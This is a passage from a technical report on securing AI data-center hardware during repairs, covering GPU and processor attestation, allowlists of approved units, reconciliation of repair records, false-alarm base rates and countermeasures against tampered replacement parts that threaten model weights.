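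On some servers, the fusing happens the first time an unused processor starts, so a bench test in the wrong machine could permanently tie a new spare to the wrong server maker. Staff should test AMD processors only in a server from the maker whose machines will use them, and label each spare with that maker's name. The fuses give some protection against firmware from other sources, but they identify only the server maker, so checking them won't show whether a technician has fitted a different processor from the same maker's stock.

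### GPUs and NVIDIA's revocation check

When one of a server's eight GPUs fails, the other seven keep their certificates and only the replacement needs re-enrolling. NVIDIA's attestation service checks the new GPU's report and returns a signed result, as Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues describe in a joint Intel and NVIDIA post.

A certificate chain shows only that NVIDIA once certified the GPU. To check whether the certificate is still valid, the verifier queries a separate revocation service, which gives the current status of each device certificate. The query can include a random number so that nobody can answer it with an old reply. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* leaves out that number and turns off verification of the reply, so it is suitable for trying out the service but not for production.

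The maker decides on revocation, which applies to every customer. A GPU that an operator has returned under warranty may be repaired and sold legitimately, so NVIDIA has no obvious reason to revoke it. An operator that doesn't want that GPU back in its servers has to remove it from its own list.

The records an operator saves determine whether anyone can later tell which GPU was checked. NVIDIA returns one overall result for each request and a separate signed token for each GPU or switch. The GPU's token includes a *ueid* (universal entity ID) field, which the token standard defines as an identifier for one individual device. The overall result is a pass for any genuine GPU with approved firmware, so an operator that keeps only this result can show an auditor that all eight GPUs passed, but not which eight they were.

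Staff can test this before they depend on it. They save the eight identifiers, replace one GPU with a known spare and run the check again. Exactly one identifier should change, and its new value should match the one they recorded for the spare. If their software discards the identifier field, they can use a fingerprint of the GPU's device certificate instead.

Customers who rent GPUs have a harder time detecting substituted parts because they can't read labels or see repair records. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Xia and Yu, 2026) defines a combined attestation result for Intel-protected virtual machines and their NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. A customer concerned about substituted hardware can ask the provider whether its attestation results identify individual GPUs and whether anyone checks those identifiers after a repair.

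### Accepting any genuine chip or only listed units

An operator can set its verifier to accept any genuine chip of the right model with approved firmware, or to accept only specific units on a list. Both policies reject crude fakes, but most parts substituted during repairs would pass the first and fail the second.

| What the technician fitted | Any genuine chip | Listed units only |
|---|---|---|
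| Counterfeit without a certified key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Genuine GPU with unapproved firmware | Rejected | Rejected |
| Genuine GPU that isn't on the work order | Accepted | Held, unless the list includes it |
| The authorized replacement, which nobody registered | Accepted | Held until someone registers it |
| Listed GPU whose board someone altered after the bench test | Probably accepted | Probably accepted |

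If a technician installs a used but genuine GPU without reporting the swap, the any-genuine-chip policy lets the server rejoin the cluster within minutes, with no alarm and no explanation required. The listed-unit policy keeps the server out until someone explains where the GPU came from, though the explanation will usually be routine.

If the list contains every spare in the stockroom, any of them will pass in any server, and the verifier won't detect when a technician installs the wrong one. If each entry also names the server the part is meant for, the verifier can catch that mistake. The operator could allow any spare in the stockroom for ordinary servers, and require server-specific entries where model weights are in use.

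Approving replacement parts takes little staff time, even for a large cluster. By the earlier upper estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 8,000 replacement parts a year. If every part had a key and two employees each spent ten minutes approving it, the work would take about 2,700 hours a year, or one and a half full-time jobs. At 3,000 parts, it would take 1,000 hours. The true figure should be lower because many replacement parts have no key to register.

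Mistakes in the paperwork add a little more. If 2% of 8,000 repairs a year had one, the verifier would wrongly hold 160 servers. At four hours each, the cluster would lose 640 server-hours out of about 110 million. Investigating each case for two hours would take 320 hours of staff time. These rates are assumptions. Even if they were ten times too low, the lost computing time would be trivial, though the staff time would matter more.

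The any-genuine-chip policy is reasonable for a small operator with nothing especially valuable to protect, or for a cluster where a separate system compares serial numbers after every repair. It also keeps working if the list is unavailable. An operator that uses a list should keep a signed copy at each site, so that a failure at headquarters doesn't stop all repaired servers from returning to service.

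### How Apple admits servers to Private Cloud Compute

Apple handles demanding AI requests from iPhones, Macs and its other devices on servers it calls Private Cloud Compute. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's original account from 2024, describes how a server gets permission to receive these requests. Factory staff inventory the components and photograph them at high resolution, then seal the server and activate a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data center, several teams check it again by comparing data from independent sources, while an observer from outside Apple watches.

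Apple issues a certificate for keys rooted in that server's security chip only after that. A user's device encrypts its request so that only particular servers can read it, and it won't send data to a server whose certificate it can't validate. This is stricter than an ordinary list of approved machines, because an administrator who overrode an alarm inside the data center still couldn't make customers' devices send data to the server.

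The signing takes place in a formal ceremony that can cover thousands of servers. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) describes a toolkit that automates most of the work and a quorum with members from three Apple teams. Every server must pass five checks before an offline certificate authority signs its certificate. The toolkit also confirms that the signing devices have issued nothing outside a ceremony. EY judged the controls effective for the year to April 2026 but did not examine the colocation companies that provide physical security at some sites.

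These documents contain less about repairs. Apple requires a chain of custody over the hardware's whole life, and its checks are meant to confirm that a server arrived in the exact state it left the factory. A server with a new mainboard wouldn't be in that state. The audit report has no separate procedure for such a server, although the toolkit can run all its checks on a single machine. Apple may repair servers and certify them again, send them back to the factory, or retire them. An operator that wants to copy the system would have to design its own procedure for repaired servers.

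In June 2026 Apple announced it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. Attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

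Having two roots of trust could be useful after a repair, because a technician seldom replaces both at once. Google Cloud uses Titan to protect the startup process and the hardware platform. If a technician replaces a GPU but not the Titan chip, the chip can at least confirm which server is re-enrolling. Apple doesn't specify whether the ledger lists individual GPUs or only whole servers. If it lists only servers, a swapped GPU might not need a new entry.

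### Who may approve the new identity

In all of these systems, someone is authorized to accept a rejected part, and that person can admit a substituted part without breaking any cryptography. A vCenter administrator can mute the alarm or add the server again. Whoever holds the operator's Intel subscription key can request membership for a new processor, and whoever edits the verifier's list can add a GPU.

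Intel's registration software can run every time a server starts, or as a set of tools that data center staff use when needed. If it runs automatically and has the subscription key, a server could enroll any compatible, genuine processor without anyone checking the work order. It is safer to keep the key on a central system that forwards a registration request only after staff have approved the processor.

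Two people, neither of whom installed the part, should approve each new identity. If each overlooked one mismatch in ten and they checked independently, both would miss only one in a hundred. Most of this benefit disappears if the second person sees the first approval and simply repeats it. The second approver should therefore open the vendor's notice themselves rather than rely on a value the first copied into the ticket.

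The vendor's advance notice, sent through its portal, should contain a fingerprint of the part's public key as well as the serial number. Vendors may not keep a record of each shipped unit's key. In that case the operator has to rely on the fingerprint from its own bench test, which shows that the part is the one staff tested but not that it is the one the vendor sent.

Every approval, muted alarm and deleted entry should go into an append-only log. Each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changes an old record, the fingerprints no longer match. An insider could still add a bad part to the list, but couldn't remove the evidence without detection. Someone who controlled the only copy could change a record and recompute all the later fingerprints, so a different team should hold a second copy. That team also has to review the entries, and is more likely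 to read a short weekly list of muted alarms and new identities without a work order than the full log.

Night repairs will sometimes need an exception. If no second approver is available and the server is needed urgently, one person could admit it for 12 hours to a group of machines with no access to model weights. The entry should expire automatically, because the person who created it will have gone home by morning.

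## Deciding whether the fitted part is the authorized one

Before two people approve a new part's identity, they need to check that the repair records support it. A normal repair leaves at least six records, written by different people at different times. Any of them can contain a mistake or a lie, but someone who wants to hide a substitution has to make all of them agree.

### Six records of one repair

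Take the server in which GPU 2417 replaced the failed GPU 1003.

| Record | Who writes it | What it should show |
|---|---|---|
| Fault ticket and work order | Operator's repair team | GPU 1003 failed in this server, and 2417 is its replacement |
| Shipping notice | Vendor | GPU 2417 left the depot, with the fingerprint of its key |
| Receiving log | Stockroom staff | GPU 2417 arrived, passed its bench test and went into a numbered bag |
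| Sign-off | Technician, and the second person who reads the label | 1003 came out, the bag was intact and 2417 went in |
| The part's own report | The GPU, through the verifier | A signature from the key that staff recorded at the bench test |
| Return receipt | Vendor's depot | GPU 1003 arrived |

Software should link these records by serial number rather than case number, because a part from the spares pool may have arrived under a different case.

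The return receipt comes last, often weeks after the server is back in use, but it is worth waiting for. If the depot receives a GPU whose number differs from the one on record, either the inventory was already wrong or someone swapped the failed GPU on the way to the depot. If nothing arrives, a GPU with a genuine label and key is missing. If the depot receives a GPU labeled 2417 while the one in the server signs with 2417's key, two parts have the same label and at least one of the labels is false.

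### What counts as a match

The fitted part counts as the authorized one when sources that no single person controls agree. Staff can test this by taking each person involved in turn and setting aside every record that person could have written or changed. The remaining records must still include one that identifies the intended unit and one that identifies the fitted unit, and the two must agree.

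Leaving out the technician's entry does little harm in this example, because the shipping notice and receiving log still list GPU 2417 and the GPU's signature still identifies it. A memory module is harder to identify because it has no key. Without the technician's entry, the only evidence of which module was fitted is a rewritable number in the inventory and the second person's reading of the label, which makes that reading essential.

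The same problem can arise in the stockroom. If one employee receives a GPU, runs the bench test and records the key, that employee could substitute another GPU before the test and copy the label. Only a key fingerprint from the vendor would then reveal the swap. If the vendor doesn't supply fingerprints, a second employee should witness the bench test.

Two records may agree only because one was copied from the other. A technician who copies the serial number from the work order into the sign-off hasn't checked the part itself. The repair software should therefore record whether each number was scanned from a label, typed in or copied from another record, and should not count a copy as a separate source.

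On a service visit, the operator should apply the test to companies as well as people. When a vendor's engineer brings the GPU, the vendor writes the shipping notice, fits the part and later issues the return receipt. It may also write the new parts list. Boyens and colleagues report that in the NIST prototype, Dell's technicians used special tools to update a server's parts list on site, and Dell then signed the new version. That list would match Dell's shipping notice, but both come from Dell. If the operator sets aside the vendor's records, it may have no record of the intended unit, which is another reason to bring parts through its own stockroom first.

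The comparison is easier for some parts, such as the Seagate drives in the same prototype. Their certificates contain the drive's serial number, so staff can check the label directly against a signed record.

### Release, hold, inspect or quarantine

| Decision | When | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The records available so far match and the server passes its tests | Return the server to work, and keep the case open until the return receipt arrives |
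| Hold | A record is missing, or two disagree in a way that could be a clerical error | Keep the server isolated while someone who didn't do the repair looks for the cause |
| Inspect | Nobody has explained the mismatch within two working days, or the seal, photographs or custody log show a problem | Take the part out, compare it with a known-good unit and repair the server with another spare |
| Quarantine and report | The signature is invalid, the maker has revoked the certificate, one serial number turns up in two places, or an inspection finds an alteration | Lock up the part, isolate the server, replace its secrets and trace the rest of the delivery |

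A mismatch between firmware fingerprints and their reference values justifies only a hold at first, because an outdated driver can cause it. An invalid signature has fewer innocent explanations.

The hold is the decision staff are most likely to get wrong, because a plausible explanation is easy to find. An explanation should predict something staff can check. Suppose the sign-off names GPU 2418 instead of 2417, and the technician thinks he took the neighboring box. If he did, GPU 2417 should still be on the shelf in its sealed bag, and somebody should go and look. If it is there, staff can check 2418's own records, approve it, and add a correction to the log without overwriting the original entry. If it isn't, they should inspect the GPU in the server.

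Boyens and colleagues automated part of this process. When their monitoring software detected a problem with a machine's integrity, it opened an incident record linked to that machine, and in their example an analyst recommended removing the machine from use. They also simulated component swaps. In one test they gave Intel's checking tool the component file for a different machine, and in another they changed the hardware configuration of a virtual machine. The software detected both. These tests show that the alarm works when the records clearly disagree. The project did not test the software against skilled attackers or measure how often legitimate repairs would set off the same alarm.

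The draft SL5 standard includes a NIST control that requires the operator to report confirmed counterfeits. Thiergart and colleagues let the operator choose the recipients, which can include the source of the part, the operator's own staff and outside bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. If the evidence points to tampering rather than ordinary fraud, it is wiser to tell the authorities before the supplier, because someone at the supplier may be responsible. Staff shouldn't send the part back for a refund until an investigator has examined it, because returning it would give the vendor the evidence.

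### Which check detects which substitution

The table compares the four kinds of substituted part with four checks. A listed-unit policy, under which the verifier accepts only registered units, applies only to parts with a key.

| Substituted part | Serial-number match | Signed identity | Listed-unit policy | Physical inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Sometimes: a forger can copy the expected number | Yes, if the real part has a key: the forger can't produce a certified one | Yes, if the real part has a key: no listed key will match | Often: materials and markings differ, but good copies can pass |
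| Used part sold as new | No, if it is the unit the seller shipped | No: the key is genuine | No, if staff registered it on arrival | Sometimes: wear or repair marks may show |
| Modified genuine part that is also the expected unit | No: the number is correct | No: the original chip still signs | No: the unit is on the list | Sometimes: only if the method can reveal that change |
| Genuine part, wrong unit | Yes, unless someone changed the label or the record | No: the part is genuine | Yes, unless the list also allows that unit | No: it looks like any other unit of its model |

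The first three checks identify the unit in the server, so the expected unit passes all of them even if someone has modified it. Firmware measurements may reveal altered firmware, but if the attacker changed only the circuit board, staff have to rely on physical inspection.

The wrong-unit row is almost the reverse, because a barcode scanner would reveal the mismatch in a second and an expensive laboratory examination would find nothing wrong. For used parts, the warranty record and usage counters are more useful than any of these four checks.

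### Eighty false alarms for one real one

Suppose a cluster needs 8,000 replacement parts a year and staff make a clerical error in 1% of the repairs. That produces 80 innocent mismatches. If one real substitution also raises an alarm, there are 81 alarms, and each has a 1 in 81 chance of being real, or about 1.2%. If staff cut the error rate to 0.1%, there are eight innocent mismatches, and the chance rises to 1 in 9, or about 11%.

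In general, if N is the number of repairs, e the clerical error rate, s the number of substitutions and d the share of substitutions that the checks detect, then

chance that an alarm is real = sd / (sd + eN)

One substitution a year is an assumption. If there were one every ten years, with a 1% clerical error rate, about 1 alarm in 800 would be real.

Cleaner records can raise the chance of catching a substitution more than better detection does, for example when staff can thoroughly investigate only 20 alarms a year, with the part out of the server, and can't tell in advance which alarms are worth investigating.

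| Clerical errors | Substitutions that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm is real | Chance of catching the one substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Half | 0.6% | 12% |
| 1% | All | 1.2% | 25% |
| 0.1% | Half | 6% | 50% |
| 0.1% | All | 11% | 100% |

Doubling the detection rate doubles the chance of catching the substitution, but cutting clerical errors to a tenth quadruples it, because staff then have time to investigate every alarm. This advantage depends on the limit of 20 investigations. An operator that thoroughly investigated all 81 alarms would save a lot of work by cleaning up its records, but would catch no more substitutions. Clean records also can't help catch a substitution that raises no alarm.

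Computer security teams have struggled with the same base-rate problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that a useful intrusion detector needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts were for true attacks. Another 49% correctly flagged activity that turned out to have a legitimate business reason, much like a part mismatch caused by a technician taking the neighboring box.

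An operator with 80 mismatches a year is much better off than that security center and has time for a first look at all of them. The greater danger is that dismissing mismatches becomes a habit. A reviewer who dismisses every one as a clerical error will be right 80 times out of 81 and may never learn about the one mistake. After a year or two, the reviewer is likely to approve the server first and write the explanation afterwards.

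The next step is to suppress the alarms. Security teams write exclusions, which tell the software to ignore a familiar harmless pattern, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that these pile up and persist. The equivalent here might be a rule to ignore mismatched power supplies from one depot while it changes its labels. The rule would remain after the depot had finished and would hide any substituted power supply from that depot. Each exclusion should therefore have an owner and an expiry date.

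Managers may not notice the habit from their usual statistics. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines an uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. In a repair system that holds each server until someone clears its alarm, that rate would be zero even if reviewers cleared every alarm without investigating it. Planting a few wrong parts, as in the drills for escorts, is a better test and gives reviewers some real mismatches to find.

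The easiest way to reduce errors is to require scanning instead of typing serial numbers wherever possible, and to block work orders from being closed with a blank field. Software can also check for common mistakes before a person sees the alarm. For example, if two technicians accidentally swapped parts between two servers on the same morning, each server will report the serial number expected from the other. The software can suggest this explanation, but someone still has to confirm both parts, because a deliberate swap could produce the same pattern.

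### How accurate repair records are

The 1% error rate is an assumption because no operator of AI data centers appears to have published an audit of its parts inventory or a measured error rate for its repair records. Google could probably calculate its own error rate, since Wen and colleagues trained their system on 81,015 repair histories from Google's H100 servers alone. However, they say security and confidentiality rules prevent the release of maintenance records.

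Public audits of government offices suggest that 1% may be optimistic. *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026), by the inspector general of the US National Archives, examined more than 25,000 equipment records. Over 2,500 had no asset tag, which staff need to track a physical device, and 78% didn't name the person using the equipment. The database also listed virtual machines, which aren't physical equipment. An older audit by TIGTA, the inspector general for the US tax service, found that the service could verify 90.6% of its computers, servers and smartphones.

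These agencies track mostly office equipment, and a missing tag is a different fault from a wrong serial number on a repair. A data center with automatic inventory software should do better. But if one repair in ten had a mismatch, a cluster with 8,000 repairs a year would get 800 false alarms, and staff would almost certainly stop reading them.

The National Archives' trouble began with a contractor that kept the equipment records in its own software and handed over incomplete and inaccurate data when its contract ended in 2022. The agency loaded the data without checking it promptly, and years of physical counts and staff surveys have not fully corrected it. The agency has since bought its own copy of the software. An operator whose service contractor keeps the repair log should insist on a complete copy every month and confirm that it can read the copy.

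Operators can measure their error rate by sampling. An auditor picks closed repairs at random, goes to the servers and compares the labels with the records. If 300 repairs contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 repairs without errors. Where possible, the auditor should choose servers that are already open or out of service, although the sample is then no longer fully random.

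### When the expected unit is the altered one

A state attacker has little reason to fit an unauthorized part, because it could tamper with the authorized one on its way to the data center or in the vendor's own depot. The serial number, key and paperwork would all be correct, so even a perfect comparison of the six records would not detect the tampering.

States have altered hardware on its way to the buyer. Schneier (2015), in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, quotes a leaked US National Security Agency document about a device that the agency had altered in transit, which later gave the agency a way to explore the owner's network. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), a Reuters report published by Nation Thailand, describes a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with NVIDIA chips that had location trackers on the boxes,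 in the packaging and inside the servers. US authorities wanted to catch smugglers, and the report doesn't suggest that the trackers could read data. Still, someone added hardware to the servers between the factory and the buyer without changing what the buyer had ordered.

The objection is correct, and better records won't expose an altered part that matches its paperwork. Comparing records still prevents an easier attack, bribing one technician to fit a different part, and it lets an operator find every part from a bad delivery once someone discovers the first. For altered parts with matching paperwork, the operator needs measures that work even if nobody detects the alteration, or that make detection more likely.

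#### Drawing spares at random

Drawing parts at random from a general stock keeps a supplier from aiming a part at one server. Cisco used a similar idea for whole shipments. According to The Register's *Cisco posts kit to empty houses to dodge NSA chop shops* (2015), the company sent equipment for its most worried customers to addresses unconnected to them. Its security chief, John Stewart, said an interceptor would "have to target all of them". NIST also suggests "blind or filtered buys" (CSF Tools, *SR-5*), which can keep a supplier from learning who will use a part.

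Suppose 100 of a cluster's 12,500 servers do the sensitive work, and they fail as often as the others. A spare drawn at random has a 0.8% chance of going into one of them, so an attacker who alters a single part will almost certainly miss. The attacker would have to alter 87 parts for an even chance of reaching at least one sensitive server. If the operator inspects a random 5% of its spares with a perfect test, the sampling formula gives a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 87. If the test detects only half of the altered parts it examines, the chance is still 89%.

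This protection disappears if every server holds model weights, because an attacker can then get them from any server. Random allocation then helps only if the vendor draws from a stock that serves many customers, so that an attacker can't tell which parts will reach this customer. Even then, it doesn't stop an attacker who is willing to alter the whole stock.

Random draws also require a large stock and software that makes the draw after the parts arrive. If the stock holds 20 days' supply, about one part in 20 will stay on the shelf for more than two months. Drawing at random also conflicts with first using the parts whose certificates expire soonest. One solution is to draw only from parts with at least a year left on their certificates and send the rest to less sensitive servers.

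#### Limiting what one part can reach

An altered part does less damage if it can reach little data and has no easy way to send it out. Thiergart and colleagues call for isolated enclaves around systems that handle protected weights, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if other defenses fail. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three months. Their draft also requires encrypted connections between AI chips, so that an altered cable or switch can't simply read the traffic.

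A slow connection protects large files much better than small ones, since a 32-byte encryption key would cross it in less than a millisecond. A slow connection also does not prevent sabotage, because an altered GPU can corrupt a training run or shut down without sending anything.

Isolation inside a server may also depend on other parts that technicians replace. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs relies on protections in the server's processor. An operator that replaces the processor or mainboard should therefore retest the GPUs' isolation, even if nobody has touched the GPUs.

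#### Probation for repaired servers

The operator can keep a repaired server away from model weights for a fixed probation period and give it ordinary work during that time. At 8,000 repairs a year, a 30-day probation would cover up to about 660 servers at a time, or 5% of the cluster. At 3,000 repairs a year, it would cover about 250. These servers keep working, so the burden is mostly in scheduling, although it would be heavy for an operator whose whole cluster does sensitive work.

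During probation, staff can watch for unexpected network connections and repeat the attestation after several restarts. They can also run calculations with known answers and compare the results with those from another server. These checks should expose parts that fail early and some crude tampering, but a patient attacker can wait until probation ends. In the document that Schneier quotes, the NSA's implant first made contact "after several months". The device may have spent much of that time in a warehouse, but a 30-day probation could easily have ended before the implant made contact. Extending probation to six months would put up to 4,000 servers on probation at once, nearly a third of the cluster. Even then, staff might not detect an implant that responds only to a certain kind of workload.

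The better argument for probation is that it allows time for slow evidence to arrive. Within 30 days, the depot should have confirmed the failed part's return, the vendor should have answered questions about serial numbers, and a laboratory may have finished examining samples from the same delivery. If any of these checks finds a problem, the suspect part has not yet had access to the model weights. Probation should therefore last at least 30 days and continue until the last record arrives.

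#### Taking samples apart

Destructive inspection can find alterations that no external test would reveal, but the operator loses the part. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests a way to use it in arms control when neither side trusts the other. Inspectors would supply several copies of a measuring instrument, and the host country could take apart all but two, which would then be used interchangeably for the measurements. If the inspectors had altered one of ten copies and the host picked eight at random to take apart, there would be an 80% chance that the altered copy was among them.

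No operator will destroy eight GPUs to use two. Destroying 1% of 8,000 parts would use up 80 parts a year, and even a perfect examination of them would have only a 1% chance of finding a single altered part. The chance of finding at least one part altered by the attacker who had to alter 87 is 58%. Destructive inspection is therefore much more useful combined with random allocation than alone. Operators can take apart a larger share of cheap parts that have wide access, such as management modules and some network cards.

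Failed parts are another source of samples. An operator with a retention contract can dissect parts that it would otherwise have to destroy. This can show whether a supplier's earlier deliveries were clean, although failed parts aren't a random sample and the result comes after the part has been in service. Auditors can also sample parts that are still in use. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose installed AI chips at random by their unique identifiers, at short notice, and check them for tampering. An operator that did this would also test its inventory records, since staff would have to find each chip at its recorded location.

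Inspectors still need to know what a genuine part looks like inside. The Register reports that Cisco searched its routers for spy chips and found none, but Stewart acknowledged that the company didn't know what such chips would look like. Comparing several units helps if an attacker altered only some of them. If the attacker changed the design or the production line, every unit will look the same, and the operator needs the maker's design files or a comparable part from another supplier. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing could bypass all the other security mechanisms, so they ask chip makers to protect the design and manufacturing stages.
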